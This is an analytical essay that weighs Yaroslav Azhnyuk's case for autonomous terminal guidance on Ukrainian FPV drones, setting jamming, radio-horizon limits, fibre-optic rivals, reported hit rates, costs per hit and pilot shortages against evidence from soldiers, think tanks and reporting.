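# Yaroslav Azhnyuk's case that jamming and scale make drone autonomy necessary for Ukraine

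## How jamming and lost radio links led Azhnyuk to onboard guidance

Yaroslav Azhnyuk is a Ukrainian entrepreneur whose company, The Fourth Law, makes software and electronics that let a small attack drone steer itself for part of its flight. He argues that Ukraine must put such guidance on board its drones because Russian jamming breaks the radio link to the pilot, too few drones hit their targets, and the country has too few trained pilots for the number of drones it builds. Both his argument and the company's first product began with the problem of the radio link.

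### The FPV drone and its radio links

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. Most carry an explosive charge, and the pilot crashes them into the target. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says they appeared on the battlefield in 2023, when artillery shells were running short, and attributes 60% of Russian losses to them. In Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, a 2026 podcast interview, Azhnyuk said they cost $400 to $500 each and that Ukraine made about 4 million in 2025.

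An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting noise at the receiver. The control receiver is on the drone, so a jammer on the target, such as a truck, has more effect as the drone approaches, until the pilot can no longer steer. The video receiver is with the pilot. If noise drowns out the video signal, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot cannot see where it is going. Azhnyuk says video jamming takes effect well before the drone reaches the target area.

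Satellite navigation uses another separate signal, which an FPV pilot can often manage without by following roads and tree lines on the screen. It matters far more to weapons that fly to coordinates. Major Viktor Kordon, who heads electronic warfare for a Ukrainian air assault corps, told Melnyk in *Artificial intelligence and space technologies* that from 2023 Russian cruise missiles and guided bombs carried a module that made their navigation much harder to disrupt.

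### How the jamming grew, 2022 to 2024

In late 2022, Ukrainian crews near Donetsk flew Chinese commercial quadcopters with little interference. Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, who commands a brigade's electronic warfare company, remembers one that survived six months of reconnaissance and bombing. In Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, he says this changed in January 2023, when his unit moved to Huliaipole in the south. Within two weeks, three of the unit's quadcopters were lost or out of action, and a larger drone had come down in a field under jamming. Later, near Bakhmut, crews often lost a drone on its first flight.

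A race over frequencies followed. The Azov brigade's drone commander, call sign Yas, described it in May 2025 in *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025). The Russians would learn to jam one control channel and quickly share the solution across their army. The Ukrainians would move to another channel, and the Russians would catch up. The same thing then happened with video. Yas rated Russian electronic warfare among the best in the world, mainly for its quantity. He also complained that so many drones now fly at once that they block each other's signals, even without Russian jamming.

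The best numbers for 2024 are for Ukrainian jamming of Russian drones. Early that year, a single standard module on a pickup could bring down an attacking FPV drone. By summer, Shutyi writes, it took four or five modules on different frequencies, and by autumn seven, more than a pickup's generator could power. Kordon says Russia sent 500 to 600 FPV drones a day against his corps on the Donetsk front, of which about 50 got near their targets and fewer than 10 hit them. He puts the Russian success rate at 3–5%, although his own daily counts work out at under 2%, and he is assessing his own department's work. Even so, the figures give some idea of what dense jamming can do to drones that rely on radio, and why an engineer in Kyiv might want drones that can work without a radio link.

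### The radio horizon

A pilot can lose the picture with no jammer anywhere near. The signals travel in nearly straight lines, and the earth curves away beneath them. An antenna at height *h* above a smooth globe of radius *R* sees as far as √(2*Rh*). Air bends radio waves slightly downward, which engineers allow for by pretending that the earth is a third larger than it is, and the distance then comes to about 4.12√*h*, in kilometres if *h* is in metres. Two antennas can reach each other as long as their horizons meet, so the distances add up:

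d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

A ground antenna on a 5-metre mast has a line of sight to a drone cruising at 80 metres out to about 46 km, but only to about 18 km if the drone drops to 5 metres. A pilot attacking a vehicle 30 km away therefore has a good picture on the approach but loses it in the final dive, at a height of roughly 25 metres. At 40 km, the pilot loses it at about 56 metres.

These numbers fit Azhnyuk's account, in which the pilot cannot see for the last 60 or 20 metres and many Ukrainian hits are now 30 to 40 km out. At any distance, a drone that drops behind a hill or woods also enters a radio shadow.

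The horizon became a serious limit only as drones began to fly farther. In May 2025 Yas said that state-supplied drones could rarely work more than 5 to 8 km beyond the line of contact. If the crew sits about 10 km behind the line, which Azhnyuk says is usual, the whole flight is 15 to 18 km. At that distance over flat ground, the curve of the earth hides only the lowest two to five metres above the ground, so jamming, crowded frequencies and terrain would have caused far more losses than the horizon.

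### From pet cameras to terminal guidance

Azhnyuk worked in consumer electronics before weapons. He studied applied mathematics at Kyiv Polytechnic, then built Petcube, which sells cameras for watching and playing with pets remotely. He lived in San Francisco from 2014 to 2020. He arrived back in Kyiv late on 23 February 2022, hours before the full-scale invasion. By his account, he first lobbied members of the US Congress, then helped start Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, and D3, a fund whose founders include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

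By 2023 Azhnyuk had concluded that the war would last and that drones were a new kind of weapon. A drone's abilities depend largely on its software, so an update can improve every drone in service overnight. He compares this to giving every Roman legionnaire a new helmet at once. Few military systems had worked this way, and he knew how to make that sort of product.

Azhnyuk set up The Fourth Law in late 2023 to work on autonomy. Its sister company, Odd Systems, began at about the same time, when the Petcube team turned to battlefield cameras (Stanislavova, 2026, *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*). On 1 December 2026 he announced that the two were merging under The Fourth Law's name. Combat drones from about 200 manufacturers have carried their products, so he has a large commercial stake in his argument.

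Azhnyuk's first premise is that the FPV drone's weak point is its link to the pilot. His list of ways a mission can fail includes mechanical faults, duds and pilots who lose their way, but much of it concerns jamming of control, jamming of video and the radio horizon. The company's answer was terminal guidance, which it sells as a module named TFL-1. The pilot still flies the drone to the target area, perhaps 30 km away, and locks on to the target once it appears on the screen, at up to about 500 metres. The software then steers. Resilience Media's *Ukraine's The Fourth Law Raises Funding in Its Quest for Autonomy* (2025) attributes that distance to the range within which a jammer at the target can usually cut the link. The software also steers through the last metres, when the drone drops below the radio horizon and the pilot loses the video. According to company figures reported by Stanislavova,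 the module adds 10% to the cost of a drone and increases mission success two- to fourfold.

Terminal guidance protects the end of the attack, where a broken link does the most damage, but the rest of the flight still needs a working connection. A pilot who loses video five kilometres from the target never sees it and can't lock on. Terminal guidance also doesn't stop friendly drones from crowding the same frequencies on the way out.

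### The rival remedy: a cable

A fibre-optic drone is an ordinary FPV drone with a spool of glass fibre, thinner than fishing line, that unwinds behind it and carries both commands and video. The connection works for the whole flight because radio noise, hills and the horizon don't affect it. Russia was the first to field these drones, in the spring of 2024. Shutyi says that by the end of that year he was facing drones his jammers couldn't stop. The Atlantic Council says Russian fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's hold on part of Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before the withdrawal of March 2025.

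Azhnyuk agrees that "optic fiber solves" the problem of losing the picture in the final dive, but he has practical objections to it. The empty spool weighs about 800 grams and every 10 km of fibre adds roughly another kilogram, so a 20 km cable adds nearly three kilograms to the drone. Carrying it takes a bigger airframe, which turns more slowly and can then lift only one or two kilograms of explosive. He thinks 30 km is probably the limit and calls 40 km very problematic. He also says that the price of fibre rose from $4 to $32 per kilometre within a few months in early 2026, because AI data centres were buying the same product.

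Soldiers confirm much of this and add other complaints. Troops who spoke to CEPA, a Washington think tank, praised the drones' performance but disliked their limited range and long preparation. Yas called the technology fragile because mishandling can tear the cable or set off the charge. In Pulitzer Center's *Killzone Donbas* (2025), an engineer who maintains such drones for the 68th Brigade says a dirty connector is enough to lose the video, and crews call him at five in the morning to say a drone won't fly. He also remembers his unit's first fibre flight, which reached two Russian soldiers inside a pipe. A radio drone couldn't have followed them in because it would have lost its signal so close to the ground.

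Yas gave a fully working fibre-optic drone about a 50% chance of striking its target, and said that a radio drone's chance of reaching its target can fall to 30%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the fibre figure leaves out drones that were faulty to begin with, and reaching a target is easier than striking it. Yas still wanted more fibre-optic drones. They made up less than 5% of his battalion's drones because, he said, the good manufacturers had a waiting list of two to three months.

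That shortage has eased a great deal. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of all the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, which includes Azov, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that the Defence Ministry's central contracts delivered 374,000 of them in 2025 and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026. Earlier, in January, an officer of the Guard's Khartiia brigade told Ukrainska Pravda, in *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), that the state met at most a third of his units' demand.

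Azhnyuk's 30 km limit on the range of fibre-optic drones is also out of date. In May a Ukrainian drone operator said during a national telethon that Russian crews in the Kharkiv region were now flying with 50 km spools, up from 20 or 30 km the year before, and that 90% of their attack drones there used fibre (Gwara Media, 2026). By Azhnyuk's rule of thumb, 50 km of cable would weigh almost six kilograms, so either the fibre has become lighter or the drones have become larger. He may well still be right that the cable reduces payload.

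His claim about price is more accurate, though at the high end. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that the cost per kilometre rose from $4 or $5 to $20 and sometimes $30 in early 2026. The Insider describes a test order with a Chinese manufacturer for 50 km reels, at an average of $27.80 per kilometre. The Defence Ministry spoke of prices moving by a factor of two to six, and in November a Ukrainian drone firm reported a tenfold rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*. Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* gives a much lower average Chinese price of $5.83, up from $2.33 a year earlier, and attributes the rise to Russian military demand. Data centres seem to be part of the cause. The American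 Ceramic Society notes that they use the same grade of fibre as drones, and that the big Chinese makers have orders into early 2027.

Twenty kilometres of fibre for a single drone cost $80 at Azhnyuk's old price and $640 at his new one, more than the drone itself. A guidance module that adds 10% to the price of a $500 drone costs $50. Yet months after the fibre price jumped, the National Guard was still flying mostly fibre-optic drones, and the Defence Ministry had rewritten its contracts so that manufacturers could pass the increase on. Buyers evidently thought the cable worked better than the module and that its unbroken link was worth the extra money.

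### Other ways to keep the link

There are cheaper and older alternatives to cable and onboard guidance. Units change frequencies and put up repeaters, which relay the signal from a better position. Yas's crews land a drone carrying a repeater on the roof of a building before they send a second drone inside, and he says the picture is then perfect. Satellite terminals are another option. One speaker in Militarnyi's report on fibre prices says that fitting Starlink now costs less than a coil of cable and would let a pilot fly from a café in Kyiv. On larger drones, relays have held up against deliberate jamming. *Ukraine deploys homemade 'flying modems' in daring drone attack* (Haslam, 2026) describes an attack on the Crimean Bridge in November 2026 in which a chain of airborne relays kept live video running while Russia tried to block it.

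Jamming and the radio horizon therefore give Ukraine a strong reason to buy some remedy, but not necessarily autonomy. Terminal guidance is a cheap remedy for the last 500 metres, but a commander with enough fibre-optic cable and pilots could accept everything Azhnyuk says about radio and still keep the pilot in control to the end of the flight. Azhnyuk partly concedes this when he says that fibre makes the link more resilient, whereas AI replaces a human, and that a drone can have both.

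## The promise of higher hit rates and the evidence of 2024 and 2025

Azhnyuk's second premise is that too few FPV drones hit their targets. He proposes the same module as the remedy and says it multiplies the number of hits. Testing that claim requires both the hit rate with guidance and the baseline rate without it, but he has mostly given only the ratio between them.

### What Azhnyuk has claimed

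In June 2025 The Fourth Law delivered guided drones to a Ukrainian marine battalion. Azhnyuk wrote on LinkedIn that, from what the company saw in the field, its TFL-1 module made an ordinary FPV drone two to three times as effective and added 10–20% to its cost (dev.ua, *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*). In July the company raised the range to two to five times in the press release announcing its first outside investment (Litnarovych, *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone Already Hitting Russian*). By September, when the manufacturer Vyriy began mass-producing drones with the module, the figure was two to four times (Hubina, 2025, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*). The company has kept to that range since.

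It also makes a complete drone with the module on board, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor puts the drone's price at about $480 and its combat hit rate at around 80%, but doesn't give the number of launches behind the hit rate.

Azhnyuk's most specific figure comes from the 2026 Latent Space interview. He said that a commander with the call sign Grom had gone from a 20% mission success rate to 71% with terminal guidance alone. He also said that Grom's kill zone, the strip near the front where a drone will almost certainly destroy anything that enters, had grown from 3 to 10 km. When the hosts asked what counted as success, he said that a target can be damaged or destroyed, that a lone infantryman is a different target from a dugout or a radio antenna, and that some drones hit without exploding. He didn't say which of these the 71% includes.

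He claims much more for full autonomy. Mission success would rise tenfold, a hundred times as many people could use the drones, and each drone would be ten times as useful because a bomber can return and fly again. These gains multiply to 10,000, the number he also gave in October 2026 in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). No hit rate can exceed 100%, so a tenfold rise requires a baseline of 10% or less. Grom's 20% could rise fivefold at most. Even the fourfold gain at the top of the company's range for terminal guidance requires a baseline of 25% or less.

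All of these figures help Azhnyuk sell the module, and none came with a count of launches or a comparison group. The closest to test results are reports from the French newspaper Le Monde, which Velhan relays in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. One front-line unit hit with all of its first 10 TFL-1 launches, including some at targets in radio shadow, and ordered 30 more modules. The Nemesis brigade then bought 100. One of its pilots, call sign Jazz, said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

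These samples are tiny. Ten hits in 20 attempts is well short of 80%, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 27% and 73%. But if the two units had the same true rate, a gap at least as wide as 10 out of 10 against 10 out of 20 would arise only about once in a hundred times, so something made the combat strikes harder than the test launches.

### How often drones hit without guidance

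The most widely quoted baseline comes from Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the government-backed defence cluster that Azhnyuk says he helped to start. Makarchuk told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets with 30–50% of their drones, that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%, and that hit rates were falling as jamming spread. *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (Hunder, 2024) also reports his forecast that AI-guided drones could reach around 80%. Makarchuk didn't explain how he arrived at these figures.

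*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a 2025 study from the London defence think tank RUSI, gives a somewhat more pessimistic estimate. It puts the share of Ukrainian FPV drones that fail to reach their target at 60–80%, depending on the sector and the operators' skill. Some of the 20–40% that arrive don't explode.

Good units did far better. In an interview with Butchenko (2024), *65% of our drones hit the enemy*, Yuriy Filatov, who headed unmanned systems at the Third Assault Brigade's headquarters, put his brigade's hit rate at about 65% and the rate across a large sample of units at 30–40%. The interview also promoted a fundraiser for drones, so Filatov too had a reason to quote a good number. But his explanation is plausible and doesn't involve AI. The brigade bought about 70% of its FPV drones through its own channels, chose models that suited its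 sector, and rebuilt outdated deliveries in its own workshops. Filatov says flying can be learned on a sofa, and he credits the whole crew: the engineer who prepares the munition, the technician who sets up the drone, the operator who turns the antenna and puts up a repeater, and the commander who picks the target.

The most informative count is also the least favorable to FPV drones. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43% of sorties ended in a hit, meaning that the drone reached the right target, struck it and exploded. The rate falls to between 20% and 30% if the count includes missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, technical trouble or interference, so the team's baseline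 depends on whether those missions are counted.

Jajcay also recorded why sorties failed, so it is possible to estimate how much guidance could have helped. Of every 100 drones launched, 43 hit and about 10 reached the target but didn't explode. Enemy jamming brought down 31, Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about brought down about three, and interference from other drones brought down at least three. The remaining 10 or so failed for other reasons, such as dead batteries, trees, power lines and pilots missing the target.

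If guidance had saved all 31 drones that enemy jamming brought down, there would have been about 25 more hits, since about a fifth of the drones that reached a target failed to explode. The hit rate per launch would have risen to 68%, a 1.6-fold gain. If every drone had reached its target, the rate would have been about 81%, which is still less than double the actual rate and below the bottom of Azhnyuk's range. Guidance could have raised the hit rate per request by more, because Jajcay's team might have accepted some of the missions it declined due to interference, but it would not have helped with missions declined due to weather.

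### What happens with guidance

The strongest support for Azhnyuk comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that Breaking Defense (2025) covered in March 2025. In it, Kateryna Bondar writes that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that a unit often needs only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies confirmed the hit rates. Azhnyuk was one of the interviewees, and the study includes a case study of his company.

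Bondar's interviewees had seen these systems in use, so their agreement is some evidence. But they were giving estimates, and the study contains no log of launches. The saving in drones follows from the hit rates, so it isn't separate evidence. At a hit rate of *p*, a crew needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit, which is five to ten at 10–20% and about 1.3 at 70–80%.

The study's claim of a "three to four times" gain fits only the top of its baseline range. An increase from 20% to 70% is a factor of 3.5, but one from 10% to 80% is a factor of eight. Operators also told Bondar that highly skilled pilots typically reach hit rates of 30–50% without guidance. A guided rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as theirs.

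She adds that the systems are accurate only to within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius". The drone will probably hit the tank or the trench, but not necessarily where it would do the most damage. A good pilot aims for the thin armour at the back of the turret, while a guided drone might strike the front, which counts as a hit but may leave the tank working.

The 80% figure appears in four places. Makarchuk forecast it in July 2024, developers were claiming it by about the end of that year, Bondar's interviewees gave it as the top of their range in early 2025, and The Fourth Law's drone is credited with it. These people build, promote and buy the same kind of product, and they talk to each other, so the four mentions are much weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be.

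"Michael", who commanded the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit and was outside that circle, disagreed. He had tested AI guidance a couple of times and called the results "quite inconclusive", according to Euromaidan Press' summary of a Forbes report by David Hambling. The software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, which was especially difficult in summer. He thought it promising against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads, but said a skilled pilot with a good technical setup could also reach 80%. If he is right, AI guidance would not raise the best crews' hit rate, though it would still save them some drones in the last few hundred metres when jamming was heavy.

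### Moving targets and early jamming

By the summer of 2025 the sceptics had considerable evidence. In June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years said in May that the technology was still "raw" and gave mediocre results on front-line drones. It had trouble homing in on moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, the distance at which Azhnyuk's company says its module can take over. But the manufacturer thought terminal guidance worked normally on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances.

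According to the institute, the head of another Ukrainian drone company said in summer 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of beside the likely targets. A drone could then lose its link soon after launch, a problem that better software for the final approach would not solve. TFL-1 has a cruise mode that holds the drone's course until the link returns, but this helps only if the jammed zone is narrow enough to fly through.

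The evidence on moving targets conflicts. A soldier who took part in the TFL-1 trials told Le Monde that the module could track a moving target from 400 metres, and CSIS describes a competing system that its makers say can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. These products use different cameras, and the manufacturer who complained to reporters in May may not have been talking about either. The evidence suggests that by mid-2025 some systems could follow a vehicle on an open road, but few could reliably follow a soldier through trees.

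Judgements about scale went out of date quickly. By October 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), last-mile targeting was standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet and The Fourth Law's modules sold for around $70. The first claim is probably overstated, since a month later Reuters described dozens of such systems, some of them fitted to thousands of drones, in a country that was building millions a year. Wide adoption would in any case show only that units wanted the module, perhaps because at $70 it was worth buying even if it helped only occasionally, and not how much it raised their hit rates.

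The best testimony from users concerns hard missions. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade had flown drones with TFL-1 since March 2025, called it "a truly effective system" in the company's July press release. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding, Launches AI-Powered FPV* gives a fuller version of his statement, in which he says its abilities show best "during special missions". He gave no hit rate. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) report that a pilot with the call sign Mex, apparently from the same brigade, told Reuters in November about a strike from 20 km away on what looked like a Russian tank. Without the additional guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it". Pavlov and Hunder don't name the guidance system, and they add that people in the industry think the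 software often still needs improvement.

Filatov had predicted something like this in 2024. He thought machine vision worked but made no sense as a mass product. He saw it as a tool for special tasks, such as flying into heavy jamming to destroy the jammer or stop the first vehicle in a column, after which ordinary drones could do the rest. If crews save guided drones for targets they could not otherwise hit, the module may be very valuable, but the gain on those missions is weak evidence of what would happen if every drone carried one.

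### The cost of a hit

The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. At $400 per drone and a 20% hit rate, a crew spends $2,000 on drones for each hit. At $480 and Grom's 71%, it spends about $680, or two-thirds less. If Grom's figures hold elsewhere, that saving would be a strong reason for an army short of money to choose the more expensive drone.

Guidance saves little per hit when the crew is better. A $400 drone with the Third Assault Brigade's 65% hit rate costs $615 per hit, and a $480 guided drone with an 80% hit rate costs $600. The table assumes the same two prices and shows how much the saving depends on the hit rate without guidance.

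| Hit rate without guidance | Drone cost per hit at $400 | Gain if guidance brings 80% | Rate at which a $480 guided drone costs the same per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Makarchuk's new pilots) | $4,000 | 8-fold | 12% |
| 20% (Grom before TFL-1) | $2,000 | 4-fold | 24% |
| 43% (Jajcay's team, per launch) | $930 | 1.9-fold | 52% |
| 50% (top of Makarchuk's range for most units) | $800 | 1.6-fold | 60% |
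| 65% (Third Assault Brigade) | $615 | 1.2-fold | 78% |

The last column supports Azhnyuk's case more than his critics might expect. If guidance adds a fifth to a drone's price, it pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by a fifth, so the hit rate does not have to double to justify buying it. Even at the Nemesis brigade's early hit rate of 50%, each hit costs $960, less than half of what a unit with a 20% hit rate pays. The $70 module adds less than a fifth to the price of a $400 drone.

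Cost per hit doesn't measure how much each hit was worth. Most of Jajcay's sorties were second strikes on targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit. A sortie cost about $500 in materiel, and a mortar shell less than $100. Precision strikes that only an FPV drone could have made were a single-digit percentage of the total. Raising the hit rate, with or without AI, is poor value when a mortar could have made the same second strike for a fifth of the price.

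### What else could raise the hit rate

Grom's rise from 20% to 71% may be real, but much of it may be due to something other than the software. Units that try a new system early tend to be keen and well organised, and they may give it to their best pilots. They may also save it for vehicles on open roads, where the software works best. Commanders whose drones are doing badly have more reason to try a new product, and results often improve after a bad spell anyway. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that more than 30 military formations use TFL-1, but Azhnyuk quoted only one commander, and nobody outside the company can tell whether Grom's results are typical or the best among them.

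The drone itself may have changed too. Fitting guidance often means replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, and a pilot with a clearer picture should hit more often even with the software switched off. Build quality may also differ. The Lupynis-10 comes complete from a single manufacturer, whereas a quarter of the drones that Jajcay's team received had faults that kept them on the ground. If only the number of hits is recorded, gains from better hardware can be mistaken for gains from better AI.

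Hit rates also depend on which flights are counted. For example, if half of all guided drones get close enough to lock on and 80% of those hit, a company that counts from lock-on can truthfully report 80%, while a brigade that counts from launch sees 40%. Terminal guidance makes the two rates easy to confuse because it starts only after the hardest part of many flights is over.

A fair comparison would be easy to run. TFL-1 has a manual mode, so a unit could fly identical drones and randomly decide before each launch whether the pilot may use the guidance. The same pilots would attack the same kinds of target in the same weeks. The unit would record every launch, every declined request and where each failed flight ended, and a reconnaissance drone would confirm whether the target was destroyed, damaged or missed. If the true rates were 20% and 71%, about a dozen launches of each kind would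 usually be enough to detect the difference. Distinguishing 80% from 65% would take about 135 launches of each kind, or 270 drones, which would cost less than $130,000 in total. According to Reuters, Ukraine was already using thousands of FPV drones a week in the summer of 2024.

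## From helping the pilot to replacing the pilot, 2025 to 2026

Azhnyuk's third premise is that nearly every FPV drone still needs a trained pilot, even as Ukraine tries to build more of them. He told Latent Space that the country aimed to raise production from about 4 million in 2025 to 7 million in 2026. He said that learning the controller takes a couple of months and that a flight to the target can last half an hour. He wants a drone that a soldier could launch with a smartphone. Ukraine's Arms Monitor quotes him comparing it to a grenade, which anyone with basic skills can use.

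Ukraine needs fewer pilots than drones because most FPV drones fly only once, while their pilots fly again the same day. Four million drones a year is about 11,000 a day. Assuming each crew launches five a day, 2,200 crews could use them all, and 7 million drones a year would take about 3,800. Rest, bad weather and casualties would make the real number several times higher. Ukraine would still need only thousands of crews, but even thousands are hard to find.

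### The shortage of pilots

In November 2025, a soldier with the call sign Alex, who supports pilot training in the National Guard's Typhoon unit, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the unit was short of pilots and even shorter of motivated people. Training a pilot from scratch, even to beginner level, took at least three months. Alex added that an FPV pilot has to be something of an engineer, able to repair a crashed drone at the position.

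Lasar's Group, a drone unit whose crews work along the whole front, also struggles to find suitable recruits. One of its deputy commanders told LB.ua (2026) that applicants say they want to "fly and bomb" but have never held a controller or even watched a video about it.

Units are also reluctant to release people for courses. In CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), a panel discussion, Senior Lieutenant Oleksandr Vorobiov described setting up an air defence school for the Third Army Corps and asking its brigades how many soldiers they would send. They said zero, half in jest, because they could train people faster on the battlefield. He was talking about air defence crews, but a brigade short of soldiers has the same reason to keep its drone pilots.

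A simpler drone would shorten the course and widen the pool of recruits. It would help less with motivation, which Alex considered the bigger problem.

### Fewer flights, shorter courses, more drones per pilot

Autonomy could ease the shortage by cutting the number of flights per hit, by shortening training, or by letting one person control several drones. These are separate claims, and evidence for one doesn't support the others. The number of crews an army needs on a given day is roughly

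crews = hits wanted ÷ (hit rate × flights per crew × drones per flight)

Suppose the army wants 1,000 hits a day and each crew can make five flights. At the 20% success rate that Azhnyuk reports for Grom before guidance, it needs 1,000 crews and 5,000 drones. At 71%, it needs about 280 crews and 1,400 drones. If each crew instead controlled five drones at once, still at 20%, the army would need only 200 crews but still use 5,000 drones. The formula leaves out training time, which affects how quickly the army can replace the crews it loses.

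CSIS reported in early 2025 that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Alex's figure of three months is much longer, probably because it describes different skills. According to the CSIS study, drone schools teach manual and automatic flying together, and the automatic part takes less than a day on average. With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies perhaps 30 km by hand before flipping a switch to hand over control. A soldier can learn to use the switch in an afternoon, but learning to fly the 30 km and repair the drone takes longer.

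Guidance could still make beginners useful sooner. Alex put the success rate at 70–80% for the best FPV pilots, 40–50% for middling ones, and as low as 20% for new ones. Grom's reported improvement is about as large as the gap between Alex's figures for beginners and the best pilots. If guidance closes that gap, a brigade could send people to the front after a basic course and get good results from them, though the course would be no shorter.

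The evidence for many drones per pilot is thinner. The best-documented system in combat is Swarmer's software, which coordinates groups of drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says that one Ukrainian unit had used it more than 100 times. The operator sets the target, and the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. The software is designed for up to 690 drones, and Swarmer has tested it with 25, but a typical mission uses three: one for reconnaissance and two bombers. The crew is also three people, or one per drone, which is still fewer than the several people who support a single flight in an ordinary FPV crew.

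Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that by August 2026 Lasar's Group had put a raid of five bombers under a single pilot to save manpower. This is the clearest case of autonomy doing what Azhnyuk wants, although the bombers presumably still need people to load and launch them.

Forecasts go far beyond five drones per operator. Azhnyuk has spoken of AI controlling hundreds of fibre-optic drones that would otherwise need an operator each. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's national security committee, said that swarms of hundreds under one operator could appear in 2026, according to dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator*. Other forecasts of twenty, fifty or a hundred drones per operator also far exceed anything Swarmer or Lasar's Group has shown in combat. The Fourth Law itself told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that people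 overuse the word "swarm", often for basic coordination, and that true swarming needs communications that can survive jamming. Swarmer says its goal is to replace all drone operators, but Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, found nobody willing to predict when the breakthrough would come.

Unmanned machines can keep soldiers out of danger without reducing the number of soldiers needed. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people still operated all the machines remotely.

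### The five levels of autonomy

Azhnyuk divides the route to a pilotless drone into five levels, inspired by those used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the drone does without a pilot | State of use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Terminal guidance | Steers itself to a target the pilot has chosen, over roughly the last 500 metres | Mass-produced and in combat |
| 2. Bombing | Tracks the chosen target, drops the bomb and climbs away | The Fourth Law launched its module, TFL-2, in 2025 |
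| 3. Target detection and engagement decision | Finds a target and decides to attack it | Detection in use; a few reports of drones choosing targets |
| 4. Navigation | Finds its own way to the target area | In use on some long-range drones |
| 5. Take-off and landing | Starts and ends the flight by itself | Pilotless take-off in use on some drones |

Drones don't reach these levels in order. According to CSIS, in early 2025 Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone could fly parts of its route autonomously, but an operator handled most of the final approach, so it had some level 4 autonomy but little at level 1. *Ukranian Drones*, a first-hand account of 18 months of visits to manufacturers, test ranges and frontline units, lists take-off, hovering and navigation to the attack area among the functions drones already perform without a pilot.

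Most of the functions needed for a pilotless mission therefore already exist on some drone. Combining them on one cheap, reliable drone is harder, as Azhnyuk acknowledges. He told Latent Space that at each level his company found "a very wide distance" between a prototype, a product ready for production in the millions, and one already built in the millions. He compared this to self-driving cars, which engineers have promised for years but which still struggle with rare situations. He also joked that about 200 Ukrainian companies were trying to solve terminal guidance, the easiest level, and that his seemed to be the only one that had.

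### The 10,000-fold claim

Azhnyuk describes a fully autonomous bomber whose user marks on a phone where the enemy is. The drone takes off, works out its position, finds a target in the assigned area, bombs it, checks the damage and flies home. He gets his 10,000-fold gain by multiplying 100 times as many users by ten times the success rate and ten times the use from each drone.

He has reasons to expect a higher success rate, since the drone needs no radio link and has no pilot who could get lost or run for cover when a shell lands nearby. But the possible gain depends on the baseline. Frontline operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10–15% of the time on most missions, so an autonomous drone that never failed would do seven to ten times better. Grom reached 71% with terminal guidance, the company's first product. A unit that did as well as his could improve its success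 rate at most 1.4-fold, so it would have little accuracy left to gain from full autonomy.

The hundredfold increase in users raises the number of people who could launch a drone but doesn't make each drone more effective. It leads to more strikes only where drones and targets are available but there are too few people to fly. Some units, such as the Khartiia brigade's, were short of drones. Targets can run short too, since most of Jajcay's sorties in 2024 and 2025 went to targets that other weapons had already hit.

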